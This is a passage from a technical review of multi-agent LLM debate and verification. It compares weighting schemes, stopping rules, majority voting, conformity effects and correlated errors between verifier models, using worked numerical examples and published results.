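Hedge's loss in a round is the weighted average of the experts' losses, using the current weights, and S is the sum over rounds of the weighted average of their squared losses. The inequality holds for the best expert too, even though nobody knows in advance which one that is. It holds even if the experts are ignorant or copy one another, or if an opponent chooses the losses. Regret is the gap between Hedge's total loss and the best expert's. With a suitable η, regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

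Four rounds are too few for Hedge's reweighting to help much. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the best fixed η for T rounds as √(2 ln(n)/T). Over four rounds, that is 0.59 for two agents and 0.90 for five agents, so MedCollab's 0.8 is a normal choice. But with σ at 0.2 and 0.5, the better specialist has a total loss of 0.80, and Hedge's guaranteed upper limit is 2.07. Hedge's total loss is 1.30, while equal weights would have given 1.40, which is also within the limit.

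The larger problem, which a longer discussion would not fix, is that the guarantee covers only the losses fed to the method. Stock forecasts can be checked against the market, but MedCollab's panel does not learn the true diagnosis between rounds, so its losses are the verifier's opinions. Over many rounds, the guarantee therefore means that the panel will do nearly as well, by the verifier's scores, as the specialist the verifier rates highest. The guarantee can hold even when a biased verifier moves all the weight to the wrong specialist. In the example with the scores swapped, the panel's total loss measured by the correct scores is 1.51, so equal weights would have been better.

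Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, bounded the harm false losses can do. Let C be the sum, over all rounds, of the largest distortion in any expert's loss that round. Regret against the truly best expert, measured in true losses, exceeds the regret measured in distorted losses by at most 2C. A few bad scores therefore add at most a fixed amount of regret, which matters less as the number of rounds grows. But a verifier that is off by 0.3 in every one of T rounds has a C of 0.3T, so the average regret it adds per round may never shrink. A better update rule wouldn't solve this, because, as Amir and colleagues point out, if the distortion hides all differences between two experts for the first C rounds, no method can tell which one to trust during that time.

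A system can avoid depending on the verifier's opinion if it has real outcomes to learn from. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), agents judge a peer's reliability by how often it was right when it gave similar answers in similar past debates. This is closer to the setting Hedge was designed for, but it requires solved cases that resemble the new one, and there are usually few of these for rare diseases, where the verifier most needs correcting.

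### Thresholds and weights on the same claims

Hard thresholds and gradual weighting can let different errors through. In an invented example, eight agents each defend a different claim, and each claim is scored in three rounds. Five of the claims are right and three are wrong. A hard threshold permanently deletes a claim the first time it scores below 0.7. Gradual weighting starts each claim at a weight of 1 and multiplies it by exp(−0.8 × (1 − score)) in each round, without normalizing. After the third round, it accepts claims with a weight of at least 0.487, the weight left by three scores of 0.7.

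| Claim | Truth | Scores | Hard threshold | Final weight | Gradual weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 | Accepted | 0.756 | Accepted |
| 2 | Right | 0.65, 0.80, 0.85 | Deleted in round 1 | 0.571 | Accepted |
| 3 | Right | 0.80, 0.60, 0.85 | Deleted in round 2 | 0.549 | Accepted |
| 4 | Right | 0.80, 0.75, 0.80 | Accepted | 0.595 | Accepted |
| 5 | Right | 0.50, 0.55, 0.50 | Deleted in round 1 | 0.313 | Rejected |
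| 6 | Wrong | 0.85, 0.75, 0.55 | Deleted in round 3 | 0.507 | Accepted |
| 7 | Wrong | 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 | Accepted | 0.619 | Accepted |
| 8 | Wrong | 0.40, 0.50, 0.45 | Deleted in round 1 | 0.267 | Rejected |

The hard threshold falsely rejects three of the five right claims and falsely accepts one of the three wrong ones. Gradual weighting falsely rejects one and falsely accepts two. It keeps claims 2 and 3, which each had one bad round, but it also accepts claim 6 because of its early scores, even though the verifier later finds the problem. Neither rule helps with claims 5 and 7, because the verifier misjudges them in every round, and averaging over rounds corrects occasional errors but not a constant bias.

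Gradual weighting has another drawback that isn't in the table. It keeps claim 8 in the discussion for all three rounds, where other agents can read it and be misled, while the threshold removes it after the first round.

Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, use both methods in a system called MACI and tested them separately. Two agents from different companies debate a diagnosis. An argument enters the record only if its evidence scores at least 0.5 and a judge model rates its overall quality at 0.3 or more, and both minimums rise as the debate stops making progress. Each agent's weight depends on a moving average of the judge's ratings:

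new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × latest rating

Old ratings fade under this rule, so a mistaken rating loses about half its influence after three more rounds. Weights also stabilize when ratings stay constant, so two agents rated 0.8 and 0.5 in every round would settle at 62% and 38% of the weight, however long they talked. Under MedCollab's rule, the first agent's share would keep growing, reaching 72% after four updates and 92% after ten.

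On 1,500 cases that listed only symptoms, MACI ranked the correct disease first 77.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 72.6% without the minimum evidence score and to 74.8% with equal weights, so the filter contributed more than the weighting. But the evidence score measures how close the cited passages are in meaning to a target description, so it tests relevance rather than support. Chang and Chang also don't report how many sound arguments the filter blocked. MedCollab's published tests don't separate the effects of filtering and weighting, because Zhan and colleagues removed the whole auditing step.

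### Adding up evidence for and against

A single weight can't distinguish a claim that nobody has examined from one with strong evidence on both sides. *SMADE-IE* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate totals for support and refutation. Its agents label phrases in a text, for example deciding whether "Amazon" is an organization or a product. If they disagree about a phrase's label, each argues for its own by quoting the text and explaining why the quotation fits. AlignScore, a separate model trained to measure whether one text supports another, rates each argument from 0 to 1. The system drops all but the two highest-rated arguments before the debate starts, and no later step can restore the others.

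Each remaining label starts with a support total, α = Qκ, and a refutation total, β = (1 − Q)κ, where Q is the label's rating and κ, between 0.8 and 1.5, sets how much that rating counts. The two totals define a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability. The system's confidence in the label is the mean of this distribution, α/(α + β).

The two agents then attack each other's quotations and reasons. AlignScore rates each attack and the part it targets, and the system turns the difference into an attack strength:

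a = 1 / (1 + exp(−8 × (rating of attack − rating of target)))

In the first round, the system adds the average of a to the label's β and the average of 1 − a to its α. Later rounds count less for parts that earlier attacks have weakened. An agent can rewrite a badly weakened part, but each rewrite starts with less credibility, and the system eventually removes the part permanently.

Suppose a label has a Q of 0.7 and a κ of 1. If AlignScore rates both attacks 0.1 higher than their targets, a is 0.69, the totals become 1.01 and 0.99, and confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.51. If it rates them 0.1 lower, confidence stays at about 0.70. A small error in AlignScore's ratings can therefore undo most of a label's initial lead in one round.

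A single scorer, AlignScore, selects the finalists, sets their starting confidence, scores every attack and determines the winner if the debate reaches its three-round limit. The formula adds these ratings as though they were independent evidence. But if AlignScore scores a label highly for a bad reason, it may do so each time, and the system's confidence will rise without any new evidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer's errors can carry over into the confidence values.

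In one of the paper's own examples, the agents disagree about whether Panoramio, a former photo-sharing site, is "media" or an "organization". Over two rounds, confidence in "media" rises from 0.45 to 0.69, while confidence in "organization" rises from 0.36 to 0.42. The commentary counts this as a success, but the example's reference labels list Panoramio as an organization. If those labels are right, the debate made the system more confident in a wrong answer.

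In many of the debates, no agent had proposed the correct label, so no scorer could have led to a correct result. Across ten test settings, this happened in 412 of SMADE-IE's 660 debates (62%). It also happened in 3,100 of the 4,766 debates held by an earlier system (65%). SMADE-IE saved a great deal of computation by holding fewer debates, but the share without a correct proposal was almost as large.

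### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a round limit. It limits computation, but the best limit depends on the model. When Tian and colleagues increased the number of rounds from two to as many as ten, Qwen2.5-7B generally improved, while DeepSeek-Math-7B sometimes got worse.

Other rules are based on how many agents agree. *MediHive* (Wang and Yang, 2026) uses such a rule to decide both whether the agents debate and when they finish. Five agents running on Llama 3.1 70B choose their own medical specialties, answer a question independently and rate their confidence. They debate only if fewer than 80% of them agree. In two cycles of debate, they challenge one another, defend their positions or propose a compromise. Whether or not they debated, they then read one another's reasoning and revise their answers in further rounds. The discussion ends when at least 80% have agreed for two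 rounds in a row or the agents reach the round limit.

With five agents, a four-to-one vote is enough to skip the debate. The dissenter can still influence the others during the revisions, but they don't have to answer its objection, so a correct minority answer can be lost.

If the agents reach the limit without agreeing, MediHive adds up the confidence ratings behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Two agents with a confidence of 0.95 would beat three with 0.6, by 1.9 to 1.8. The agents rate their own confidence, and no verifier checks the ratings. Accuracy was still higher with this rule than with a plain vote (84.3% against 82.4% on MedQA, and 78.4% against 76.6% on PubMedQA), though Wang and Yang ran no significance tests. They also didn't test MediHive without its conditional debate, so the effect of conditional debate is unknown.

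Some of the wrong answers came from cases in which all the agents had chosen the same wrong option with high confidence, typically for rare conditions or unusual symptoms. Such cases never trigger a debate and meet the stopping rule at the first opportunity. Requiring agreement for two rounds filters out brief, coincidental agreement, but agents that share a mistake will usually still share it one round later. Whether a debate would have helped in these cases depends on how often debate corrects wrong answers and how often it makes right ones wrong.

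MedCollab stops when its chain of diagnoses and its final diagnosis have stayed the same for two consecutive rounds, or after round four. A specialist that the verifier wrongly favours at the start gains weight, which makes the chosen diagnosis less likely to change and the discussion more likely to end early. In the example where the verifier was wrong for two rounds and right for two, the weights recovered only in round four. If the diagnosis had stayed the same through the first two rounds, MedCollab could have stopped before the correction began.

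## When a verifier does better than a majority vote

A majority vote needs several independent answers but no debate or verifier. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much debate adds to such a vote. They tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to professional medicine. Average accuracy was 72.1% for a single copy, 76.9% for a vote over the five first answers, and 73.8% for the best of nine debate settings. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single copy averaged 62.0%, the vote 72.4%, and the best debate setting 69.9%.

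They also found that how a program reads the agents' answers can reverse the result. With the method from Du and colleagues' original study, debate scored 75.3% on grade-school mathematics and the vote scored 67.0%. When each agent had to give its answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and debate scored 88.7%. The older method had often failed to recognise right answers, so part of debate's early advantage may have come from the scoring.

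### Why mixing answers doesn't help on average

Choi and colleagues explain the result by modelling each agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour per answer. The chance that an agent gives a particular answer is the share of balls in that answer's colour. Each time the agent reads an answer, it adds a ball of the matching colour.

Suppose five identical agents each start with an urn holding six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each agent reads all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the urn then holds nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. In a particular debate, the share could rise to 73% if all five answers were right or fall to 40% if all were wrong, but these changes cancel out on average. A quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its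 current value, is called a martingale. A gambler's money in a series of fair bets is another example.

The theorem applies only to the average agent, so the group's vote can get worse. In this example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time on the first answers and 67.5% of the time after one exchange. All the agents have read the same five answers, so an unlucky first round misleads them all.

The result depends on three assumptions:

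- Every answer an agent reads counts equally, whatever reasons come with it.
- An agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, but can fail if each reads only its neighbours in a ring.
- No new evidence enters between rounds.

Agents that run on different models usually break the second assumption, and searching for documents breaks the third. A verifier is meant to break the first by giving right answers more influence than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents weight answers by a confidence score that tends to be higher for right ones. Using more varied agents improves only the debate's starting point. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), an agent's own critique of the debate has the same effect as the confidence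 score if it favours right answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat voting under other assumptions. The theorems are compatible, and which one applies depends on whether the agents' judgements tend to favour right answers.

Real debates fit the martingale only roughly. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds. That was true on professional medicine, but on formal logic the average for Qwen agents fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The measurements also appear to start after the first exchange. On grade-school mathematics, separate runs of Qwen averaged 87.1%, while debating agents averaged 77.4% in round one, so the largest change may have come before the measurements began.

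To measure what a perfect signal of correctness would add, the researchers locked in each correct answer as soon as an agent gave it. Average accuracy after five rounds was 82.9%, six percentage points above the majority vote. When agents instead kept any answer that matched the last majority, which requires no answer key, accuracy reached only about 76%.

### Recoveries and damage

A system can beat the vote only by getting questions right that the vote gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues divide these into questions where some agent's first answer was right and questions where none was. They call the share of the former, out of all questions, recoverable headroom. The gain over the vote is then

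gain = headroom × recovery rate + share with no right proposal × new-correct rate − share the vote gets right × damage rate

The recovery rate is the share of headroom questions that the system answers correctly. The new-correct rate is the same share for questions that no agent initially answered correctly. The damage rate is the share of the vote's right answers that the system turns into wrong ones. The formula follows from these definitions, so it holds for any system, however it works internally.

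Suppose the vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, and at least one agent has the right answer on 12 of the others. A system that recovers half of the 12 gains six points. If it damages 5% of the vote's right answers, it loses 3.5 points, for a net gain of 2.5. At 10% damage it loses seven points and ends up one point below the vote. Setting the gain to zero gives the most damage a system can afford:

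break-even damage rate = (headroom × recovery rate + share with no right proposal × new-correct rate) / share the vote gets right

In the example, the break-even rate is 6/70, or 8.6%, assuming the system finds no new right answers. If the vote were right on 90 questions and the headroom were five, the same recovery rate would give a break-even rate of 2.8%. A verifier therefore has to make errors less often to beat a vote that is already good.

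The damage rate differs from the verifier's false rejection rate because rejecting a right answer does damage only if the system then picks a different answer. When all the agents agree, the system may have no other answer to pick.

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that could overrule the majority vote. Three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. The vote was right on 74.3% of them, and the outvoted agent was right on another 10.0%. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, read the debates that ended in a split vote and ruled on each. It recovered 70 of the 175 correct minority answers (40%), but it also overturned 94 correct majority answers (about 7%). Overturning more than 5.4% of the correct majority answers was enough to outweigh the recoveries, so accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

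A small statistical classifier did better by intervening less. It used signals such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, and it made 39 right changes and nine wrong ones, for a gain of 1.7 points. This gain is probably too high, because He and colleagues tuned the classifier's threshold for each dataset on the same predictions they used to report the result. With the best single threshold for all datasets, the gain was 1.1 points.

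### Two small models

Zhao and colleagues tested their account on Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. Each team had four agents, all copies of one model with small random changes to their weights. In each of five rounds, the researchers prompted the agents to verify their previous answers against their peers' answers. The only separate verifier was a judge that broke ties, so the results show how well agents check one another.

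The table covers teams that the researchers selected using mathematics competition problems and then tested on 300 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test. They selected some teams using an answer key and others using only patterns of agreement between agents. The last two columns are derived from the published figures.

| Team | Vote right | Headroom | Recovered | Newly correct | Damaged | Gain | Damage rate | Break-even rate |
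|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no answer key | 72.3% | 11.7 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | +4.0 | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen, answer key | 75.3% | 8.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 | +1.3 | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| OLMo, no answer key | 55.3% | 14.7 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 | +3.0 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| OLMo, answer key | 54.0% | 15.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | +2.3 | 3.7% | 8.0% |

All four teams stayed below their break-even rates. But on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, all four OLMo teams ended 0.3 to 1.7 points below their initial votes. The right answers were available, with 3.3 to 6.3 points of headroom, but the teams lost more through damage than they gained.

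Most of the gains came from discussion. Averaged over five test sets, letting the judge break ties among the first answers raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.4 points after three rounds of debate. By round five, the agents were unanimous on 95.8% of questions, up from 66.5%, and headroom had shrunk from 7.9 points to 1.1. The agents had all adopted some of the correct minority answers and dropped others.

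Zhao and colleagues also report that Qwen teams with more initial headroom gained more from debate, with a correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation arises because headroom and gain are both measured from the accuracy of the same initial vote, so an accuracy that is low by chance raises both.

Debate also uses more compute than a vote over four answers, so a vote over 20 is a fairer comparison. Ordinary debate with Qwen beat the 20-answer vote by an average of 3.2 points across eight sets of questions. Most of that lead came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote scored 30%. Without that set, the average lead was 0.8 points.

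### How much support the right answer needs

Zhao and colleagues add verification to the urn model by letting a verifier put in extra balls for the answers it finds convincing. The right answer's share grows only if

support the verifier gives the right answer / all the support it gives > the right answer's share so far

Suppose one of four agents has the right answer and the other three agree on a wrong one. Ignoring the model's own initial leaning, the right answer has 25% of the support. If a verifier adds as much support as two more agents would and gives 40% of it to the right answer, that answer's share rises to 1.8/6, or 30%, even though the verifier favoured the wrong answer. If two of the four agents had been right, the same 40% would have lowered the right answer's share from 50% to about 47%. A mediocre verifier can therefore help on questions where few agents are right and do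 harm where many are.

A verifier may give the right answer a larger share of the balls it adds and still not overturn the majority. If the wrong answer leads three to one, the right answer starts two balls behind, so the verifier must give it over two balls more than it gives the wrong one. A verifier that adds only two balls in total can't do this, however accurate it is.

The condition explains why verification helps in some cases, but checking whether it holds in a new case requires knowing the right answer. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, avoid this problem by assuming that a verifier may abstain but never certifies a wrong claim. Under that assumption, a system that overruled the vote only when the verifier certified a different answer would never replace a right answer with a wrong one. They argue that a vote is enough when independent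 agents answer a single question, and that checking matters more when a task consists of linked claims, because settling one can settle others. A diagnosis often consists of linked claims, but the verifiers tested so far do certify wrong claims, so they don't meet the assumption.

### Changing only what the peers say

An agent that switches to the right answer during a debate may have checked the argument for it or may have copied a peer. To isolate the effect of the messages, Zhao and colleagues used 50 saved debates for each combination of model and test set, all with some right and some wrong first answers. They changed only the messages from the agent's peers and kept the question, the agent, its first answer and the candidate answers the same.

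The agents were prompted to verify, and the table shows their accuracy after three messages. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | No evidence | Support for the right answer | Same support, answer withheld | Reasoning from another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Redux | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GPQA | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
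| OLMo-3-7B, MMLU-Redux | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.655 | 0.315 | 0.225 |

The average doubled, but nearly all of the increase came from OLMo. When instructed to verify, Qwen gained two questions out of 50 on MMLU-Redux, compared with 15 under a plainer prompt that asked it to compare solutions. The samples are small, but the instruction to verify may have made Qwen harder to persuade even when its peers were right.

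The experiment shows that messages can change an agent's decision when the candidate answers stay the same. It doesn't show that the agent verified anything, because every supporting message favoured the right answer. An agent that copied whatever three peers told it would score close to 1. The control that withheld the answer doesn't rule out copying, since an agent can't copy an answer that no message names.

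Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring judgement. The researchers took right and wrong arguments of equal length, removed the stated answers and measured how each changed the probability the agent gave to the right answer. Agents favoured the right answer more after a right argument than after a wrong one, but so would a gullible reader who followed each argument to its conclusion. Better evidence of judgement is that right arguments moved agents towards the right answer further than wrong arguments moved them away from it, for both models on both tests. However, agents without evidence were wrong about two thirds of the time, so wrong arguments may have had less room to mislead them.

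### When the messages can be wrong

In an ordinary debate, nobody filters the messages for correctness. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested how right and wrong peer answers affected four older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, saw answers from six scripted peers without reasons, and answered again. When all six peers were wrong, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, compared with 15.6% when the peers were split. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7% when the peers were split.

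These averages combine very different models. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when its peers were right, but gave up 95.5% of its right answers when its peers were wrong. Gemma 2 9B corrected only 5.0% and gave up 18.4%. A test with only right messages would make Qwen look like an excellent judge of evidence, when it was really copying. Models also copy answers that aren't attributed to a peer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models shown a bare statement of an answer, with no source, abandoned 66.5% of their right answers when the statement was wrong and corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers when it was right.

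Telling models to be more sceptical reduces damage, but it also reduces recovery. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested six methods on 23 open models. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the strongest published method helped models keep 7.9 points more of their right answers against wrong peers, but made them accept 15.3 points fewer corrections from right ones. The exception was having models work through the question before answering, which improved the two figures by 7.2 and 9.6 points on MMLU subjects where models could usually derive the answer. It did not improve both on GPQA or on factual recall. This fits the condition on support, because a sound derivation adds evidence about which answer is right and an instruction to be sceptical does not.

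Experiments with scripted peers probably exaggerate how often models abandon right answers. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), ten models that read images gave up right answers more often when shown three invented peers who all agreed on another answer than when shown real peers' answers. After seeing real peers' answers, all ten models corrected some of their mistakes, and five showed no measurable loss of right answers. But adopting a peer's reasoning in a real debate can also spoil about as many answers as it fixes. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 487 cases in which an agent in a five-agent debate adopted a peer's reasoning. The agent went from wrong to right in 146 cases, went from right to wrong in 166, and stayed wrong in 175.

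In a much larger count, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) replayed 6,525 debates, each between three copies of an open model, in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. Debate corrected the initial vote in 804 cases and changed it from right to wrong in 251. This raised accuracy by 8.5 points, far more than the martingale model allows.

Some of those corrections may only reflect broken ties. When all three agents disagreed, the researchers broke the tie in the initial vote alphabetically, so a debate could be credited with a correction just because it brought the agents to one answer. In a follow-up, debating agents were 1.4 to 4.8 points more accurate than agents that revised alone, seeing only their own previous answers, when ties counted as wrong. When ties received the credit expected from a random choice, debate ranged from 1.6 points better to 0.4 points worse. Much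 of the benefit of having peers in that follow-up therefore came from agreeing on a single answer, not from better judgement.

The damage rate also varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised their answers about equally often, but Llama's panels lost 8.5% of their right majorities and Claude's lost 2.2%. Even a low damage rate can outweigh the corrections. GLM-4.6 lost six of 152 right majorities (3.9%) and corrected five of 48 wrong ones. Its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%, so the initial vote was slightly better than the debate on those 200 questions.

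## Errors that the checker shares with the checked

A verifier helps most when it makes different errors from the agent it checks. If both treat the same false statement as true, the verifier accepts it from the agent, and the exchange looks the same as if both were right. How often this happens depends on how accurate the two models are and how much their errors overlap.

### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

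Take a set of false claims and two checkers that judge each one separately. Let E₁ be 1 when the first checker accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ the same way for the second checker. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the two false acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂. False agreement is the event that both accept, so its rate is the average of the product E₁E₂. Since covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages,

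false agreement = p₁p₂ + covariance of E₁ and E₂.

The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim at rate p₁p₂. Positively correlated errors raise that rate. If each checker accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.3, the rate is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.088. Out of 1,000 false claims, 88 get past both checkers, compared with 40 if their errors were independent.

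In a debate, an agent's false claims are mostly ones it would itself accept as true, not a random sample. If the first model is the agent, it accepts 200 of the 1,000 false claims, and the verifier accepts 88 of those 200. The verifier would therefore pass 44% of this agent's false claims, even though it accepts only 20% of false claims in general. Testing a verifier on false claims from elsewhere can make it look much stricter than it will be in use.

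The table shows what happens when a different second checker joins the same first checker.

| Second checker | False acceptance rate | Correlation with the first | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% |
| Independent | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| Less correlated | 20% | 0.2 | 7.2% |
| More accurate | 10% | 0.3 | 5.6% |
| Less correlated but less accurate | 30% | 0.2 | 9.7% |

Halving the second checker's error rate helps more here than cutting the correlation by a third. A checker whose errors are less correlated can even make results worse if it makes more of them.

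### Checkers from different model families

Designers often pick a verifier from a different company, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using five datasets and 15 open models from five families. The claims ranged from simple facts and popular misconceptions to inferences from a passage. They recorded how likely each model was to answer "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

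With one type of probe, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 for two models of the same family to 0.26 for two of different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Part of the explanation is that two families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average and could only appear in mixed pairs. With those models excluded, mixing families lowered false agreement by 0.9 points with the first type of probe and not at all with the second. The benefit is still small because, under the formula, about half of false agreement comes from chance overlap, which a lower correlation doesn't affect.

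Individual pairs varied far more, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. Some pairs share very few errors, but a designer can't identify them by who made the models.

The probes had less false agreement than the models' own answers (9.1% against 13.3%) when both gave "true" equally often. Almost all of the difference came from the probes' higher accuracy, which reduced the overlap expected by chance from 9.3% to 5.4%. The extra overlap from correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

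These results might not hold for a verifier that reasons before it answers, because the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and based the family comparison on probes. The models also judged fixed claims from existing datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may correlate more when models judge each other's writing.

### A test with complementary claims

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that knowledge. They pair each claim with a complement so that exactly one of the two is true, as with "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A checker that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two checkers that each accept both have accepted the same false claim.

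Each pair contains one true claim and one false claim, so if two checkers both accept both claims, they have agreed on a false one. The share of pairs in which this happens is the minimum rate of false agreement. Suppose two checkers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The test shows a rate of at least 6%, although the real rate is 10%.

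The other four errors went undetected because at least one checker was consistent. If both checkers say that 61 is larger than 72 and deny that it is smaller, they make the same mistake without contradicting themselves. Two correct checkers would also accept one claim and reject its complement. Only someone who knows the right answer can tell the two cases apart, so collecting more verdicts doesn't help.

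When the models answered in their usual way, the test certified 71–98% of their false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from a tendency to answer "Yes" to everything, and correcting for that tendency lowered the share to 30–78%. The share was as low as 5% on one dataset for the probes, which the researchers had trained on both claims of each pair. A more consistent checker contradicts itself less, so the test certifies less of its error.

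Testing whether verifiers accept a claim and reject its complement does not catch errors they share, which is a serious weakness in medicine. If two verifiers both believe that nitrofurantoin works in patients with an eGFR of 24, they will accept the claim that it is suitable for such a patient, reject the claim that it is unsuitable, and pass the test. The two claims also have to be exact complements. "The rib fracture explains his breathlessness" and "a blood clot explains his breathlessness" can both be true, so accepting both is not a contradiction.

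### Nine judges and about two votes

Adding more judges runs into the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to what a verifier does when it compares a claim with a passage. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items in the main test, and their most common label counted as correct.

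The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's does. Suppose each judge's error has variance v and every two judges have correlation φ. The average error of k judges then has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, while for n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting these equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Five judges would provide 1.96 effective votes on average. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would provide only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.56.

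All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore a useful sign of correctness, but a far weaker one than if the judges' errors were independent, in which case only about 0.02% of unanimous answers would be wrong. A system that skips its verifier whenever the agents agree would have let all 29 unanimous errors through.

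Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. Choosing judges from different families didn't solve the problem either. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. More complex voting rules helped little, even when they used the correct answers to set each judge's weight.

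### Shared mistakes or ambiguous questions?

Ambiguous questions may explain some of these shared errors, since people also disagree about these items. When a question is ambiguous, all nine judges may choose a reasonable answer that isn't the most popular one. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the items with the most human disagreement. On average, 35% of people had chosen the same answer as the panel.

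Kohli compared the judges with people on this test and two others. Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, a benchmark with a fixed answer key in which a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers.

| Test | Effective votes, nine models | Effective votes, ten people | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 5.79 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
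| SNLI (same task, other texts) | 2.35 | 4.78 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing between two hypotheses) | 2.48 | 4.03 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | not tested | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison favours the people, who seem far more independent than the models. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels per item from the answers of 100 people, whose most common label also defined the right answer. If 90 of them made the same mistake, the test would count it as correct. The models' answers don't define the right answer, so all nine models can be wrong at once.

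Human disagreement explains only a small part of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. They provided even fewer on RewardBench, where the right answer doesn't depend on a vote, than on the main test. Ambiguity probably inflates the number of errors that all nine judges share, but it isn't the main reason they fail together.

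Mistakes in an answer key could also make models seem to fail together, since every model that knows the right answer would be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined this for 15 small models estimating unfamiliar quantities. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of outliers. The paper's audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, too few to account for most of the shared error.

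### More capable models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

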